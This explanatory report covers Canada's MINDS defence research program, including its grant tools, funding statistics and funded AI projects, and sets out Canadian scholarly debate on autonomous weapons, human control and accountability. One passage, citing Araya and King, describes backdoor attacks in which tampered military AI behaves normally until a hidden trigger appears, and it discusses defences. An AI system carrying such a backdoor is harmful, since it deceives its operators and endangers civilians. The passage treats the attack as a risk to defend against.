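# Canada's MINDS Defence Research Program and Academic Work on Military AI Ethics

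## How MINDS chooses and funds research

Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS) is the program through which Canada's Department of National Defence pays outside experts to study defence policy. Universities, think tanks, companies, non-governmental organisations and individual researchers in Canada or abroad can apply. Subjects range from recruitment to Arctic defence and have included artificial intelligence since the program opened in 2019. Canadian work on the ethics of military AI also comes from scholars working without MINDS money and from other parts of the department.

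Three terms come up throughout that work. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Meaningful human control is the demand that people know enough about a weapon's use, and have enough power over it, to be responsible for it. Responsible military AI is the approach that permits military uses of AI if they follow principles such as reliability, accountability and human judgement.

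### Where the program came from

MINDS grew out of the Defence Engagement Program, a smaller grant scheme that officials wanted to make "not just bigger, but better", according to the Department of National Defence's *Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security Program* page. In its 2017 defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, the federal government promised to invest more in outside expertise. As a result, annual funding for academic outreach rose from $500,000 to $4.5 million, and the department launched MINDS in June 2019. The department's *Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS)* annual report for 2019-20 lists four differences from the old program: benefits for both officials and researchers, research networks lasting several years, a fund for urgent requests, and the return of scholarships. The department's *Details on transfer payment programs* now lists MINDS among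 its transfer programs with planned spending of $5 million or more.

The department's policy branch, under the Assistant Deputy Minister (Policy), runs MINDS. The same branch develops Canada's defence policy, so the people who pay for the research are also among its intended readers. The wider audience is the "Defence Team", the official name for the civilian department and the Canadian Armed Forces together (DND/CAF).

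A team that wants to study whether the forces should use an AI system, and under what rules, can apply to MINDS. MINDS does not fund technology development, so work to develop or test such a system goes to a sister program, Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS).

### The five tools

A Targeted Engagement Grant is a one-time payment for a single study, workshop, conference or publication, which the recipient must finish within 12 months. For years the Department of National Defence capped these grants at $50,000, but it announced in its *Application guide* for the grants that the limit would rise to $100,000 from the fall 2026 competition. Undergraduate and master's students compete for up to $10,000 in a separate stream, the Young MINDS Initiative.

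Collaborative Networks get the most money, up to $250,000 a year for up to three years, or $750,000 in all. The Department of National Defence's *Collaborative Networks* requires the director to be a Canadian citizen with a post at a Canadian institution. Members must come from at least three regions of the country and at least two kinds of organisation, such as a university and a think tank. In each year from 2023-24 to 2024-25, 15 teams applied and three won. One of the first three networks, at Concordia University, worked on AI and autonomous systems.

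The third tool is scholarships, which the department offers with the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), the federal body that funds most academic research in those fields. SSHRC's *Department of National Defence MINDS Scholarship Initiative* lists the 2026-27 rates as $40,000 a year for one to three years of doctoral work and $70,000 a year for a two-year postdoctoral fellowship. Indigenous master's students can receive $17,500 for one year on top of their main award, and holders of other federal research awards can receive a $10,000 supplement. The department also pays $100,000 for one Canadian expert to spend five months at the NATO Defense College in Rome.

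The remaining two tools work on request, according to the Department of National Defence's *Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS)* home page, and the department advertises no fixed sum for either. The Expert Briefing Series lets officials invite a specialist to speak to them. The Rapid Response Mechanism is contingency money for advice needed too urgently to hold a competition. In 2021-22, for example, $82,000 of it went to two research projects, one on sexual misconduct in the forces and one on the stress that LGBTQ2S+ members and veterans face.

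### From Policy Challenge to final report

The selection process starts with the Policy Challenges, a list of topics on which the Department of National Defence wants outside help. Staff draw it up after consulting senior leaders across the Defence Team, and every applicant for a grant, network or scholarship must address at least one item. The 2019-20 list had 13 items. The August 2026 list, *MINDS Defence Policy Challenges*, has five, each with a set of research questions.

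AI's place on the list has changed in a way that matters for ethics research. In 2019-20 "The Role of Artificial Intelligence" was a separate challenge, and one of its questions concerned the legal and ethical issues the forces should consider when they develop, test and use AI, including how to avoid building in bias. AI kept its own heading at least through 2021-22. By 2023-24 the department had folded it into "Emerging Technologies", where it shares a challenge with cyber, space, autonomous systems and quantum technology, under a title that begins "Accelerating Adoption". Two of that challenge's nine questions leave room for work on ethics. One concerns norms of responsible behaviour in space, cyber and new technologies, and the other concerns governance models for "secure, ethical, and rapid innovation". A scholar who wants to argue for limits on autonomous weapons can still fit a proposal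 under either question.

MINDS calls for grant proposals each spring and fall. Applicants fill in a standard form with strict character limits and attach a detailed budget. Projects must be social science or policy work clearly relevant to Canadian defence, and technical research is ineligible. Government employees and members of the forces are also ineligible, apart from certain part-time reservists. This includes staff of the Canadian Defence Academy, and therefore professors at the military's own colleges.

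Assessors then score each proposal on three criteria:

| Criterion | Share of score | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 60% | Useful and timely advice on the chosen challenges; plans to involve officials, students and the public; good use of technology |
| Innovation | 20% | Something new in the topic, method or audience |
| Diversity | 20% | Varied perspectives in the team and design; attention to how the issue affects different groups; steps against unintended bias |

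According to the Department of National Defence's *Targeted Engagement Grants* page, MINDS funds the highest-scoring applications. The largest share of the marks goes to usefulness to the department, and scholarly quality is not a separate criterion. A reviewer at a research council would spend much of their time on whether the method can answer the question.

The department publishes the scoring criteria and their weights but does not disclose who assesses the proposals, or whether anyone outside government reads them. A Steering Committee of senior representatives from across the Defence Team reviews and endorses the funding recommendations, according to the Department of National Defence's *MINDS Annual Report 2020-2021*. Staff in the policy branch, who manage the program day to day, presumably draft those recommendations. In 2021-22, staff revised the scoring rubrics to make them more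 rigorous, according to the department's own *Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS)* annual report for that year. Rejected applicants cannot appeal, and the program no longer gives them individual feedback because it receives too many applications.

This matters more for AI ethics than for, say, a procurement conference. Some applicants in the field will argue that Canada should give up weapons its forces might want, and officials would be marking their proposals. There is no public evidence that such proposals do worse, but outsiders can't check because the department lists the projects it funded and not those it turned down.

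The scholarship competition is the only one in the program where academic merit clearly comes before the department's preferences. Merit review committees first judge applicants without seeing their statements about defence relevance, and the department then ranks those who pass by relevance. SSHRC also tells applicants that critical perspectives are welcome, including ones that challenge the terms of the Policy Challenges.

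Recipients of a Targeted Engagement Grant can spend it on research assistants, travel, translation, publication and event costs, but not on honoraria, university overhead or course release (paying a university to free a professor from teaching). The grant therefore suits a workshop or a short study better than a professor's sustained research. Recipients must credit MINDS in public materials, let members of the Defence Team attend any event the grant pays for, and give the government a free licence to use the results. Within 60 days of finishing, they must submit a final report that includes their accounts and a list of publications, explains how the project advanced the policy debate, and states how many defence and security officials it engaged.

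### The competition in numbers

In 2024-25 the department received 176 regular applications for Targeted Engagement Grants and 20 from students. It funded 58 and 9. That is a success rate of 33 percent for regular applicants and 45 percent for students, or 34 percent overall. Applicants asked for $7.35 million and got $2.7 million, about 37 cents on the dollar. These counts come from the Department of National Defence's *Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS)* annual report for 2024-25, and they look quite different from those of earlier years:

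| Year | Regular applications | Regular awards | Success rate | Student applications | Student awards | Requested | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-20 | 84 | 45 | 54% | 5 | 4 | $3.19M | $1.73M |
| 2020-21 | 94 | 44 | 47% | 12 | 6 | $4.07M | $1.84M |
| 2021-22 | 88 | 43 | 49% | 7 | 3 | $3.65M | $1.82M |
| 2023-24 | 131 | 55 | 42% | 7 | 3 | $6.2M | $2.6M |
| 2024-25 | 176 | 58 | 33% | 20 | 9 | $7.35M | $2.7M |

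In the first year, a regular applicant had a better than even chance of receiving an award. Five years later the chance was one in three, because applications had doubled while awards had risen by less than a third. The budget limited the number of awards. In 2024-25 the department had $2,891,582 for MINDS grants and spent all but $814 of it, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Section 20* of the federal accounts.

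Regular grants in 2024-25 averaged roughly $45,000, close to the old maximum. The new maximum is $100,000. If recipients keep requesting nearly the full amount and the budget doesn't change, the department will be able to fund about 30 regular projects a year instead of 58.

In 2024-25, applicants named Emerging Technologies in 44 proposals, and 23 of the funded projects had named it, more than any other challenge in both cases. The 23 projects were not necessarily about AI or AI ethics. Each applicant may name up to three challenges, so technology can be a side issue in a project counted here. The category also includes quantum computing and other technologies, so a workshop on quantum sensors in the Arctic would count even if it didn't address AI. The total can also miss relevant work, since a project on public attitudes to military AI might appear only under the challenge about Canadians'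 understanding of defence.

The figures are also weaker evidence that assessors favoured technology than they seem. Of the 44 proposals that named Emerging Technologies, 23 succeeded, or 52 percent, well above the overall success rate. But successful applicants named more challenges each (at least 2.5 on average, against about two for all applicants), which raises the apparent success rate for almost every topic. Across all 14 challenges, 44 percent of mentions came from successful proposals. Emerging Technologies did somewhat better than that, Arctic defence did much better (17 of 23), and culture change in the military did much worse (7 of 41). The only way to find out how much AI ethics work MINDS has funded is to go through the individual projects.

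### Is there unmet demand?

MINDS received 131 applications for $6.2 million in 2023-24 and awarded 55 grants worth $2.6 million, according to Michael P.A. Murphy's January 2026 policy brief, *A Modernization Agenda for Defence Research and Defence-Relevant Research in Canada?* Murphy, who directs the Centre for International and Defence Policy at Queen's University, sees good news in the rejections. His count of 131 includes seven student applications that the Department of National Defence's *Annual Report 2023-2024* lists separately, but excluding them raises the success rate only from 42 to 44 percent. IDEaS also turned down most applicants, signing 64 projects from 198 proposals in its main competitive stream in 2022-23.

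Murphy infers from these "robust rejection rates" that Canada has "latent capacity" for defence research which needs only more money to activate. Murphy therefore recommends that the government expand both programs and enlarge the supplements that the department adds to ordinary research council grants. At SSHRC these supplements are small: $10,000 on a grant of up to $100,000, or $20,000 a year for up to three years on a grant of up to $500,000. Murphy also wants Canada to count defence research funded by other departments toward its NATO spending target, which would cost almost nothing. The brief treats the need as urgent partly because AI and autonomous weapons will change military tactics, ethics and organisation, and Murphy argues that engineers cannot work through those changes without the social sciences and humanities.

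The later figures support this argument. Between 2023-24 and 2024-25, the number of unfunded regular applications rose from 76 to 118, and the gap between money requested and money awarded grew from $3.6 million to about $4.65 million. The demand is real, but it is harder to say whether there is capacity for more good research, because a rejected proposal may have been excellent, mediocre or ineligible, and the department does not publish how many were good enough to fund. Some may also be resubmissions. Queen's hosts two MINDS networks, so its researchers could benefit from the expansion. I still expect a larger budget to produce more good research, but the rejection rate alone is not enough to estimate how much more, let alone how much of it would be about AI ethics.

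## The AI and autonomous weapons projects that were funded

Since 2016, the Department of National Defence has awarded nine grants totalling $315,263 for projects mainly about the ethics, law or responsible use of military AI. Four came from the former Defence Engagement Program and five from MINDS. The department has also funded a research network at Concordia University whose mandate included ethics, and a series of projects on applying AI. This information comes from the department's *Funding Results* page, dated August 2026, which lists the recipient, amount and purpose of grants going back ten years.

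The descriptions on that page are plans. Many begin "Funding will support", and they don't show whether the recipient finished the work or how good it was. For example, the entry for a Carleton University AI conference still describes it as upcoming, though it was scheduled for March 2020, the month Covid-19 shut down much of Canada. The page also omits scholarships, expert briefings and rejected proposals. No grant description for 2021-22 mentions AI, but the Department of National Defence awarded 28 scholarships and hosted 21 briefings that year, according to its *MINDS Annual Report 2021-2022*, and some of those may have dealt with AI ethics.

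The table below sorts grants by title and stated purpose. "Ethics" projects are mainly about ethics, human control, legal review, trust or responsible use. "Adoption" projects are mainly about AI or autonomous systems and look at what these systems can do for defence or how the forces could adopt them.

| Year | Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016-17 | Arizona State University | $25,000 | Workshop on meaningful human control | Ethics |
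| 2016-17 | Article 36 (UK) | $16,500 | Study of human control in weapons reviews | Ethics |
| 2016-17 | University of Ottawa | $25,000 | Conference on trust in automated military systems | Ethics |
| 2017-18 | SIPRI (Sweden) | $25,000 | Conference on weapons reviews and new technologies | Ethics |
| 2019-20 | Carleton University | $48,434 | Conference on AI in defence, security and intelligence | Adoption |
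| 2019-20 | University of Windsor | $42,500 | Conference and report on dual-use AI | Adoption |
| 2020-21 | University of Waterloo | $50,000 | Speaker series on the ethics of battlefield AI | Ethics |
| 2020-21 | Project Ploughshares | $24,200 | Study of allies' policies on military AI | Ethics |
| 2023-24 | CIGI | $50,000 | Policy framework for ethical military AI | Ethics |
| 2023-24 | Archipelago of Design | $50,000 | Workshops on using generative AI | Adoption |
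| 2024-25 | SIPRI (Sweden) | $50,000 | Study of responsible AI procurement | Ethics |
| 2024-25 | CDA Institute | $31,000 | Workshop on the role of autonomous systems | Adoption |
| 2025-26 | BASIC (UK) | $49,563 | Study of best practices for responsible use | Ethics |
| 2025-26 | Canadian Global Affairs Institute | $50,000 | Three workshops on AI, autonomy and uncrewed systems | Adoption |

### From human control to responsible use

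The four early grants, totalling $91,500, funded projects on how to keep new weapons under human and legal control. Arizona State University planned a workshop on meaningful human control for September 2016 and intended to present the resulting policy options at the United Nations that December. Canadian officials noted that the workshop would also let the Judge Advocate General, the forces' chief legal officer, contribute to the debate.

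Article 36, a British organisation, is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. It proposed to interview specialists in AI, military policy and these reviews, then write a framework for judging human control as part of a review. It timed the report for the December 2016 review conference of the UN Convention on Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons.

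The University of Ottawa's law faculty followed with a two-day conference in June 2017 on how trust in automated systems relates to meaningful human control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) got its first grant for a September 2017 conference on weapons reviews. That conference covered cyber weapons and human enhancement as well as AI and robotics, so only part of the $25,000 in the table went to AI.

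The descriptions of the five MINDS grants use the words "ethics", "ethical", "trustworthy" and "responsible". The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in any grant description after 2017. Waterloo's online speaker series in 2020-21 was about the ethics of using AI on the battlefield. Project Ploughshares, the peace research institute of the Canadian Council of Churches, proposed in the same year to examine how allies were adopting AI in weapons and other systems and what rules they had set. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, offered recommendations on a framework for the ethical use of AI in Canadian military strategy. SIPRI's second project was about how governments should buy military AI responsibly.

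The most recent project, by the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), aims to identify best practices that Canada and its allies could follow. It also covers the effects of military AI on climate change and on diversity and inclusion, a broad scope for one $49,563 study. The agreement ran from 19 September 2025 to 31 October 2026, according to the Department of National Defence's *Exploring Best Practices for the Responsible Military Use of AI*, so the final report to the department is due around the end of December 2026. Under "expected results", the same record gives only a general statement of the purpose of all Targeted Engagement Grants, so outsiders have nothing specific to check the finished study against.

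The wording changed because recipients were asking a different question. In 2016 they were working out what control people must keep over a weapon for its use to be acceptable. By 2023 most of them assumed the forces would use AI and asked how to use it well. This doesn't show that officials steered them, since applicants write their own proposals and may have followed the wider debate or guessed at what would score well.

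No grant description mentions AI in 2021-22 or 2022-23, although AI still had its own heading among the Policy Challenges in 2021-22. Three of the five MINDS ethics grants came after the department had moved AI under "Emerging Technologies", so the loss of a separate heading evidently did not exclude ethics projects.

Ethics grants remain a very small part of the program. The department's totals above cover five of the years from 2019-20 to 2024-25 (2022-23 is missing). In those five years, the department made 270 targeted grants worth about $10.7 million. Four were ethics grants, worth $174,200, or 1.6 percent of the money.

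### The Concordia network

The largest AI award on record under MINDS, worth more than all five MINDS ethics grants combined, went to Concordia University in Montreal in the program's first year. Kash Khorasani, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, directed the network it funded. The Department of National Defence's *Collaborative Network on Public and Defence Policy Challenges and Innovations on AI* lists the award as $250,000 for the period from 1 October 2019 to 31 March 2021.

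The network's researchers were to study AI, autonomous systems and cyberspace "through a lens of accountability, transparency and trust", and to look for policies to reduce risk and "create a connected battlespace". They also promised to develop best practices and framework guidelines for military use of these technologies. Because the network belongs partly with the ethics projects and partly with the adoption projects, it is counted in neither total here.

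Concordia announced a much larger sum than the $250,000 in the official record. In a university press release, *$2.25 M to develop next-generation cybersecurity, AI technology and policy*, Parial (2020) put the MINDS award at $750,000, part of $2.25 million that Khorasani received from the department over three years. The other $1.5 million came from IDEaS, the department's technology program, for work on protecting unmanned vehicles from faults and cyber attacks. The press release may have quoted the most a network could get over three years, or the department may have paid for later years under another agreement.

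The network's output almost certainly includes 50 briefing notes from a Concordia project called the Security-Policy Nexus of Emerging Technology (SPNET), although the department's entries for the network never use that name. Robert Engen, a historian of war who has taught at the Canadian Forces College, lists the notes in an annex to *When the Teeth Eat the Tail* (Engen, 2023), a study of Canadian defence AI. Khorasani and Nematollahi (2025) state in *Where Policy Meets Technology* that the department funded SPNET under MINDS, and Khorasani co-wrote 42 of the 50 notes. Several notes also carry most of the network's official title, and Concordia filed them under headings that match two of the Policy Challenges the network had chosen.

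Only 12 of the notes date from before the agreement ended in March 2021. The other 38 appeared between May and November of that year. The funding may have continued, or the team may have finished late using the money it had left.

The subjects range from facial recognition and privacy to semiconductor supply chains. Eight titles, all from August 2021 or later, contain the word "ethics" or "ethical". Four of these are consecutive parts of the series "Ethical AI in Defence", and one, by Kari Zacharias and Ketra Schmitt, is about the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons. An earlier note argues for specialised military AI inspectors. Some titles occur twice, so the 50 notes probably represent fewer than 50 distinct pieces of work.

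Khorasani and Nematollahi themselves report a total of more than 100 policy briefs, briefing notes and technical advisories. That figure is credible because Engen lists only the notes on AI, and the file numbers in the annex run up to 118. Khorasani and Nematollahi also describe a framework for governing AI that would require systems that can explain their outputs, decisions that an auditor can trace, legal privacy protections, fair results, and rules that officials revise as technology and society change. They also call for binding international agreements on AI in defence. A military that adopted all of this would have to change how it buys, tests and oversees software.

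The network produced a lot of written work, but it is less clear whether it produced the guidelines it promised. The evidence is a magazine article that the director and a doctoral student wrote four years later, and it does not name a document where an officer or official could find the guidelines.

### The adoption projects and the balance between the groups

The first AI projects MINDS funded were about adopting the technology. In 2019-20 it funded Carleton's conference, which was meant to bring together 19 experts and 50 people from government, universities and business, and to lead to a special issue of a journal. It also funded Windsor's conference on dual-use AI (technology with both civilian and military applications), whose organisers hoped to set up a task force with industry. Carleton's conference fits the adoption group least clearly, because AI's "implications" could include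 ethical ones.

The later projects are more practical. Archipelago of Design, a Toronto organisation that runs workshops for the military, invited defence professionals to experiment with generative AI in 2023-24. A year later, the Conference of Defence Associations Institute (CDA Institute) planned a one-day event on how the Defence Team could use autonomous systems through procurement and training. The clearest example is the Canadian Global Affairs Institute's three workshops, funded in 2025-26, whose stated focus is "advancing the development, adoption, and integration" of emerging technologies in Canadian defence, with lessons from NATO allies and the war in Ukraine.

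These five grants total $221,934, and the five MINDS ethics grants total $223,763. In each of the last three years, the department funded one project of each kind. These figures do not show adoption projects crowding out ethics projects, but the two now share the funding, whereas in 2016-18 no grant was mainly about adopting AI.

The near-tie depends on how one sorts the doubtful cases. Two of these lean towards ethics or governance. One is a 2024-25 Project Ploughshares roundtable on the diplomacy of governing AI and other technologies ($47,090). The other is the 2025 Canada-United Kingdom Colloquium on the future of war ($50,000), whose broad agenda included legal and ethical limits.

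Four other projects lean towards adoption. In 2019-20, Valens Global, an American consultancy, and Carleton proposed building an AI tool to forecast violence by armed groups while avoiding bias in its design ($49,860). CIGI studied how countries like Canada could adapt to AI's military effects in 2020-21 ($33,500). In 2024-25, Carleton examined faster ways to buy AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems ($49,780), and the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal held a workshop on generative AI, space and cyber security ($50,000). With all six projects included, funding for adoption totals $405,074, compared with $320,853 for the other group. A $10,000 student project at McMaster University on the global AI arms race fits neither group because it treats AI mainly as a threat to Canada.

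### Where the ethics money went

Five of the nine ethics grants went to organisations outside Canada. SIPRI received two, and Arizona State, Article 36 and BASIC received one each. Together, the five grants were worth $166,063, or 53 percent of the ethics funding. Foreign recipients are much rarer in the program as a whole, winning about 16 percent of all grants in 2016-18 and about 12 percent in the three years from 2023-24. None of the five adoption grants went to a foreign organisation.

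That difference is real, although nine grants is a small sample and one institute received two of them. Part of the reason must be that the early projects were aimed at UN meetings, where a few specialist groups did much of the work. Of the five MINDS grants, the first three went to Canadian organisations and the latest two went abroad. This hardly matters if the department only wants good advice, since SIPRI had been working on weapons reviews with Canadian money since 2017. But if officials want people in Canada they can consult, a one-year grant to a London think tank does little to train them.

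A network could do that, but MINDS has not funded a second one devoted to AI. After its first year, the program announced 20 more network awards, up to 2026-27, and none has AI in its name or description. On its own, this is weak evidence of lost interest, because MINDS funds only two or three networks a year and five networks that won more than once received 11 of those 20 awards, which left little room for new subjects. The department also does not disclose whether Concordia applied again. Still, the Arctic network that started at the same time as Concordia's has won two further awards.

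The closest successor is Triple Helix, which first won funding in 2023-24. It brings together the Canadian Global Affairs Institute, Carleton's Norman Paterson School of International Affairs, and industry. The institute describes it as a hub for thinking creatively about emerging technology and linking it to Canadian defence strategy, policy and planning. In its summary, the department added continental defence, cooperation with allied forces, and closer ties between government, researchers and companies.

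In 2026-27 Triple Helix won a second award, for work closer to procurement. The team will help the department explain to industry what equipment, technology and services it needs, and identify technologies that Canada should be able to produce for itself. The department does not publish the amount of either award. At the program's maximum of $250,000 a year, one year of funding would exceed all five adoption grants combined, so the even balance between ethics and adoption probably holds only for the small grants. Neither of the department's descriptions of the network's work mentions ethics, law or human control, though some of the work on emerging technology may well touch on ethics.

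## What the scholars argued about military AI

Scholars in Canada, and some abroad whom the department funded, disagree about whether an army may use weapons at all if nobody approves the individual attacks. For example, an officer might launch a small drone that searches a stretch of road and attacks any vehicle matching a profile stored in its software. The scholars also disagree about what the officer would have to know about the drone and who should be held responsible if it destroys the wrong vehicle.

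MINDS funded some of the scholars' work. Other pieces appeared before the program existed, and several list no funder. Recipients must credit MINDS publicly, so a missing credit is some evidence against a grant, but not proof. The funding of those works is best treated as unknown.

### May a machine select human targets?

*Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017), the best-known Canadian argument about military AI, called for an international ban on the weaponization of AI. The ban would cover only weapons that remove meaningful human control over lethal force, leaving many other military uses of AI alone. Ian Kerr held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, and his co-authors Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup were among the country's leading AI researchers. More than 200 members of the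 research community joined the appeal, according to the University of Ottawa's *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada*. MINDS did not fund the letter, which came out 19 months before the program began.

This campaign rests on two objections. The first is that leaving a decision to kill to a machine is wrong in itself. Australian researchers, in a letter released at the same time, placed such weapons on the wrong side of a "clear moral line", according to The Conversation's *Dear Prime Minister*. The second concerns responsibility. Bengio later signed a global pledge against "life-taking decisions for which others – or nobody – will be culpable", as quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio among Canadians signing global pledge against AI weaponry*. Both texts also predate MINDS. If a drone never hit the wrong vehicle, the objection about responsibility would be much weaker, but the moral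 objection would still apply.

In *Running Out of Time for the Desecuritization of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Okello and Niazi (2023) made the practical argument that such weapons could mistake a civilian for a soldier. They described weapons whose sensors and software look for anything that fits a "target profile". According to the University of Waterloo's *AI, Ethics, and Warfare Series* page, MINDS funded their policy brief, one of nine that students wrote after a workshop at the university.

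Okello and Niazi also gave the main reply, which is that autonomous weapons may be more accurate than weapons that people operate, so an army that gives up autonomous weapons may end up using cruder force close to civilians. This is a serious argument, since few people would prefer a human error that kills ten to a machine error that kills two. But an accurate weapon can still hit the wrong target. A drone could strike exactly the vehicle its software selected, and that vehicle could be a farmer's truck. Okello and Niazi offered no figures comparing the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of soldiers, so the claim that precise machines would spare civilians still needs testing.

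Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares suggested in a MINDS-funded report, *Charting the Way Forward* (2021), that the duty to avoid harm could involve prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. Nishtha Gupta, a master's student at the University of British Columbia, went further in a September 2025 article for Policy Options, a Canadian public affairs magazine. Gupta wanted Canada to refuse any AI-assisted weapon that can pick out and attack people unless a human decides on the attack. The article credits no grant, so its funding is unknown.

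The drone is hard to classify under either proposal. Its profile describes a vehicle, so a manufacturer could say that it targets objects, but vehicles usually have drivers. A rule that covered only weapons that search for human bodies would permit the drone. Extending the rule to weapons that target crewed vehicles would forbid it, along with a large share of the autonomous weapons an army might want. Neither Marijan nor Gupta said which they meant.

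### What must a commander know and be able to stop?

Requiring a person to approve each attack would not necessarily solve the problem. Gupta cited reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds approving each strike on people listed by an AI system called Lavender, although they knew that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. This practice would formally satisfy Gupta's own rule, because a human made each decision.

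In *Trust by Design?*, Marijan (2025) discussed the same 20-second figure more cautiously. Israel has not disclosed how its systems or procedures work, so outsiders can't tell how typical the accounts are. It is also hard to tell from the 10 percent figure whether the software increased errors, because Gupta gave no error rate for analysts working without it.

Gupta proposes what some scholars call a "right to hesitation", meaning that people need enough time and room to deliberate before they contribute to violence. An operator should have the time and information to halt any potentially lethal action. In *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence* (2025), a paper on a conference in Ottawa, Alexander Salt instead saw a military advantage in speed, noting that AI may let Canadian commanders decide faster than their opponents and so disrupt the opponents' plans. The two aims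 can coexist if software speeds up the search and officers use the time saved to deliberate. In the reported Israeli practice, that time went into approving more targets.

Having time to decide is of little use to an officer who doesn't understand the weapon. *Responsible AI for defence applications* (2021), a Project Ploughshares article whose funding is unknown, warned about "black box" systems, whose outputs even their designers cannot explain. It added that explanations are not enough, because a fully explained function can still be illegal. For example, an officer might know exactly why a drone selects ambulances as targets, and would then have a reason to ground it.

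Testing can also miss hidden attacks. Araya and King (2022), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Defence and Security*, described one in which a system behaves correctly until it meets a particular trigger. An enemy who had tampered with the drone's software might make it ignore any truck with a certain mark on the roof, or attack friendly trucks. Developers can train a system on hostile examples to make it more resistant, but Araya and King expected sophisticated opponents to get around that defence if it were used alone. They wanted a careful analysis of such attacks before deployment and regular reviews afterwards.

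CIGI published both Araya and King's paper and *Trust by Design?*. MINDS funding is plausible for both, since CIGI's MINDS grants were on closely related subjects. But *Trust by Design?* names no grant, and there is no confirmed link for Araya and King's paper, so the funding of both is unknown.

Marijan took the phrase "trust by design" from work on industrial AI. It means that a military should rely on a system only as far as evidence justifies, and should build the means of checking it into every stage of its life. Arranged in the order in which a weapon would meet them, the safeguards look like this:

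| Stage | Safeguard | Applied to the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Clear claims about performance, with evidence | The maker measures how often the software confuses the profile with other vehicles |
| Weapons review | A check that people can control the weapon effectively | Lawyers examine the abort function as well as the warhead |
| Before deployment | A "human agency impact assessment" | Planners work out how many drones one operator can follow, how the software fails, and who may call off an attack |
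| Use | Trained operators, continuous monitoring and logs | An operator watches the search, and the system records each match |
| After an incident | An investigation and an accountable commander | Investigators study the log, and an officer answers for the launch |

The impact assessment is the most original part. Since 2019 the Canadian government has used a questionnaire to assess the risks of automated decisions in its civilian work, and Marijan wanted a similar one for any AI that influences the use of force. It would assess how the software affects its users' judgement, which an ordinary software test would miss.

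Marijan's proposals include two kinds of human control. One requires an operator to actively approve every attack on a target that AI has identified. The other requires an autonomous weapon to have a human commander who can intervene or abort. A drone that attacks without approval fails the first standard but could pass the second if its commander had a live feed and a stop button. The difference matters most when an enemy jams the radio link, because a drone that needs approval then holds its fire, while one that only allows a veto may attack with nobody able to stop it.

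*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) mainly argues that buyers could enforce standards for responsible AI before a weapon exists. SIPRI published the paper with funding from MINDS and the Dutch defence ministry. Goussac and Boulanin reviewed policies and research, interviewed officials and other specialists, and held a closed workshop. They advised militaries to write principles into their requirements before inviting bids, because adding them to a finished product is harder. They also said officials should ask whether they need AI for the task at all, and should be able to test suppliers' claims themselves.

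Militaries designed their procurement systems for hardware such as the F-35 fighter, which took about 15 years from concept to first delivery. Many now want to buy AI much faster, and they could drop safeguards to save time. Writing for these governments, Goussac and Boulanin argued that procurement reforms are also a chance to add safeguards. If officials buy software in repeated short rounds, for example, they can name a decision-maker for each round. Goussac and Boulanin identified where safeguards could go but wrote less about whether they work, because they found it difficult to establish how states were applying their principles in faster procurement.

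BASIC is studying the same relationship between operator and machine in its MINDS-funded project. It plans to compare Canada's approach with those of key partners and look for gaps in oversight, accountability and escalation management. It has published these aims but no findings so far.

### Who answers for an error?

Suppose a drone destroys a minibus full of farm workers because the minibus looks like an army vehicle from above. Okello and Niazi reported that scholars disagree about whether to hold military officials, designers or manufacturers liable. Each could blame the others, since the officer relied on the test results, the designers never saw the road where the strike happened, and the manufacturer met the contract.

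Marijan's *Trust by Design?* gave the simplest answer, which is that the state must investigate and a human commander is accountable. This guarantees that someone is held responsible, but it could punish the wrong person. If an enemy had planted a hidden trigger in the software, or the maker had concealed poor test results, the officer might have had no way to foresee the attack on the minibus.

Salt wanted clear guidelines to relieve commanders of part of this burden, so they would not have to work out alone whether each use of AI meets accepted standards. That would be fairer to the officer, but if the officer follows the guidelines and the drone still hits the minibus, responsibility has to move to the people who wrote the guidelines or approved the weapon. Salt did not discuss who those people would be.

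The contract can settle some of this in advance. Goussac and Boulanin noted that it determines what the supplier must prove and who is accountable for particular risks and failures. Gupta would also require suppliers to give independent reviewers event logs, software version records and full explanations after an error, and would bar any system whose supplier could not provide them. With those records, investigators could at least tell whether an error came from a bad launch decision or a bad software update.

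Defenders of precise weapons have a strong objection here. If the drone killed fewer civilians than pilots do, grounding it so that there was always somebody to blame would lead to more civilian deaths. But accountability also has practical benefits. As Marijan pointed out in the 2021 report, people who understand how a system reached a result can find out where it went wrong, and a military that can't do this will probably repeat the error. Families of the dead also need someone they can seek a remedy from. These are good reasons to demand logs and investigations, but weaker reasons to reject a weapon that has both and a proven record of sparing civilians. Opponents of such a weapon would have to rely on the moral argument instead.

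### What Canada's allies agreed on

Project Ploughshares used its MINDS grant to find out how far governments had settled these matters. For *Charting the Way Forward*, Marijan compared Germany, Spain, the European Union and the 13 members of the AI Partnership for Defense, a group that the United States launched in October 2020 and that includes Canada. Marijan drew on policy documents, published research, a survey of experts and webinar discussions.

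Marijan found shared commitments to reliable technology and an appropriate role for human judgement, but no specific blueprint for responsible AI in defence. Marijan could list defence principles from the documents of only four of the 13 members (Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States) and from the EU. Respect for rights was the only principle all five shared. Marijan did not list accountability for France, or reliability for Canada and the UK.

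Civilian guidelines looked more uniform. Of 84 AI ethics documents from companies, public bodies and research institutions, 73 mentioned transparency or something close to it. Marijan expected this principle to be difficult to apply to militaries, which have reasons to keep their capabilities secret. The allies also meant different things by human control. They could all agree that a drone must be reliable and lawful but still disagree about whether an officer must approve each attack.

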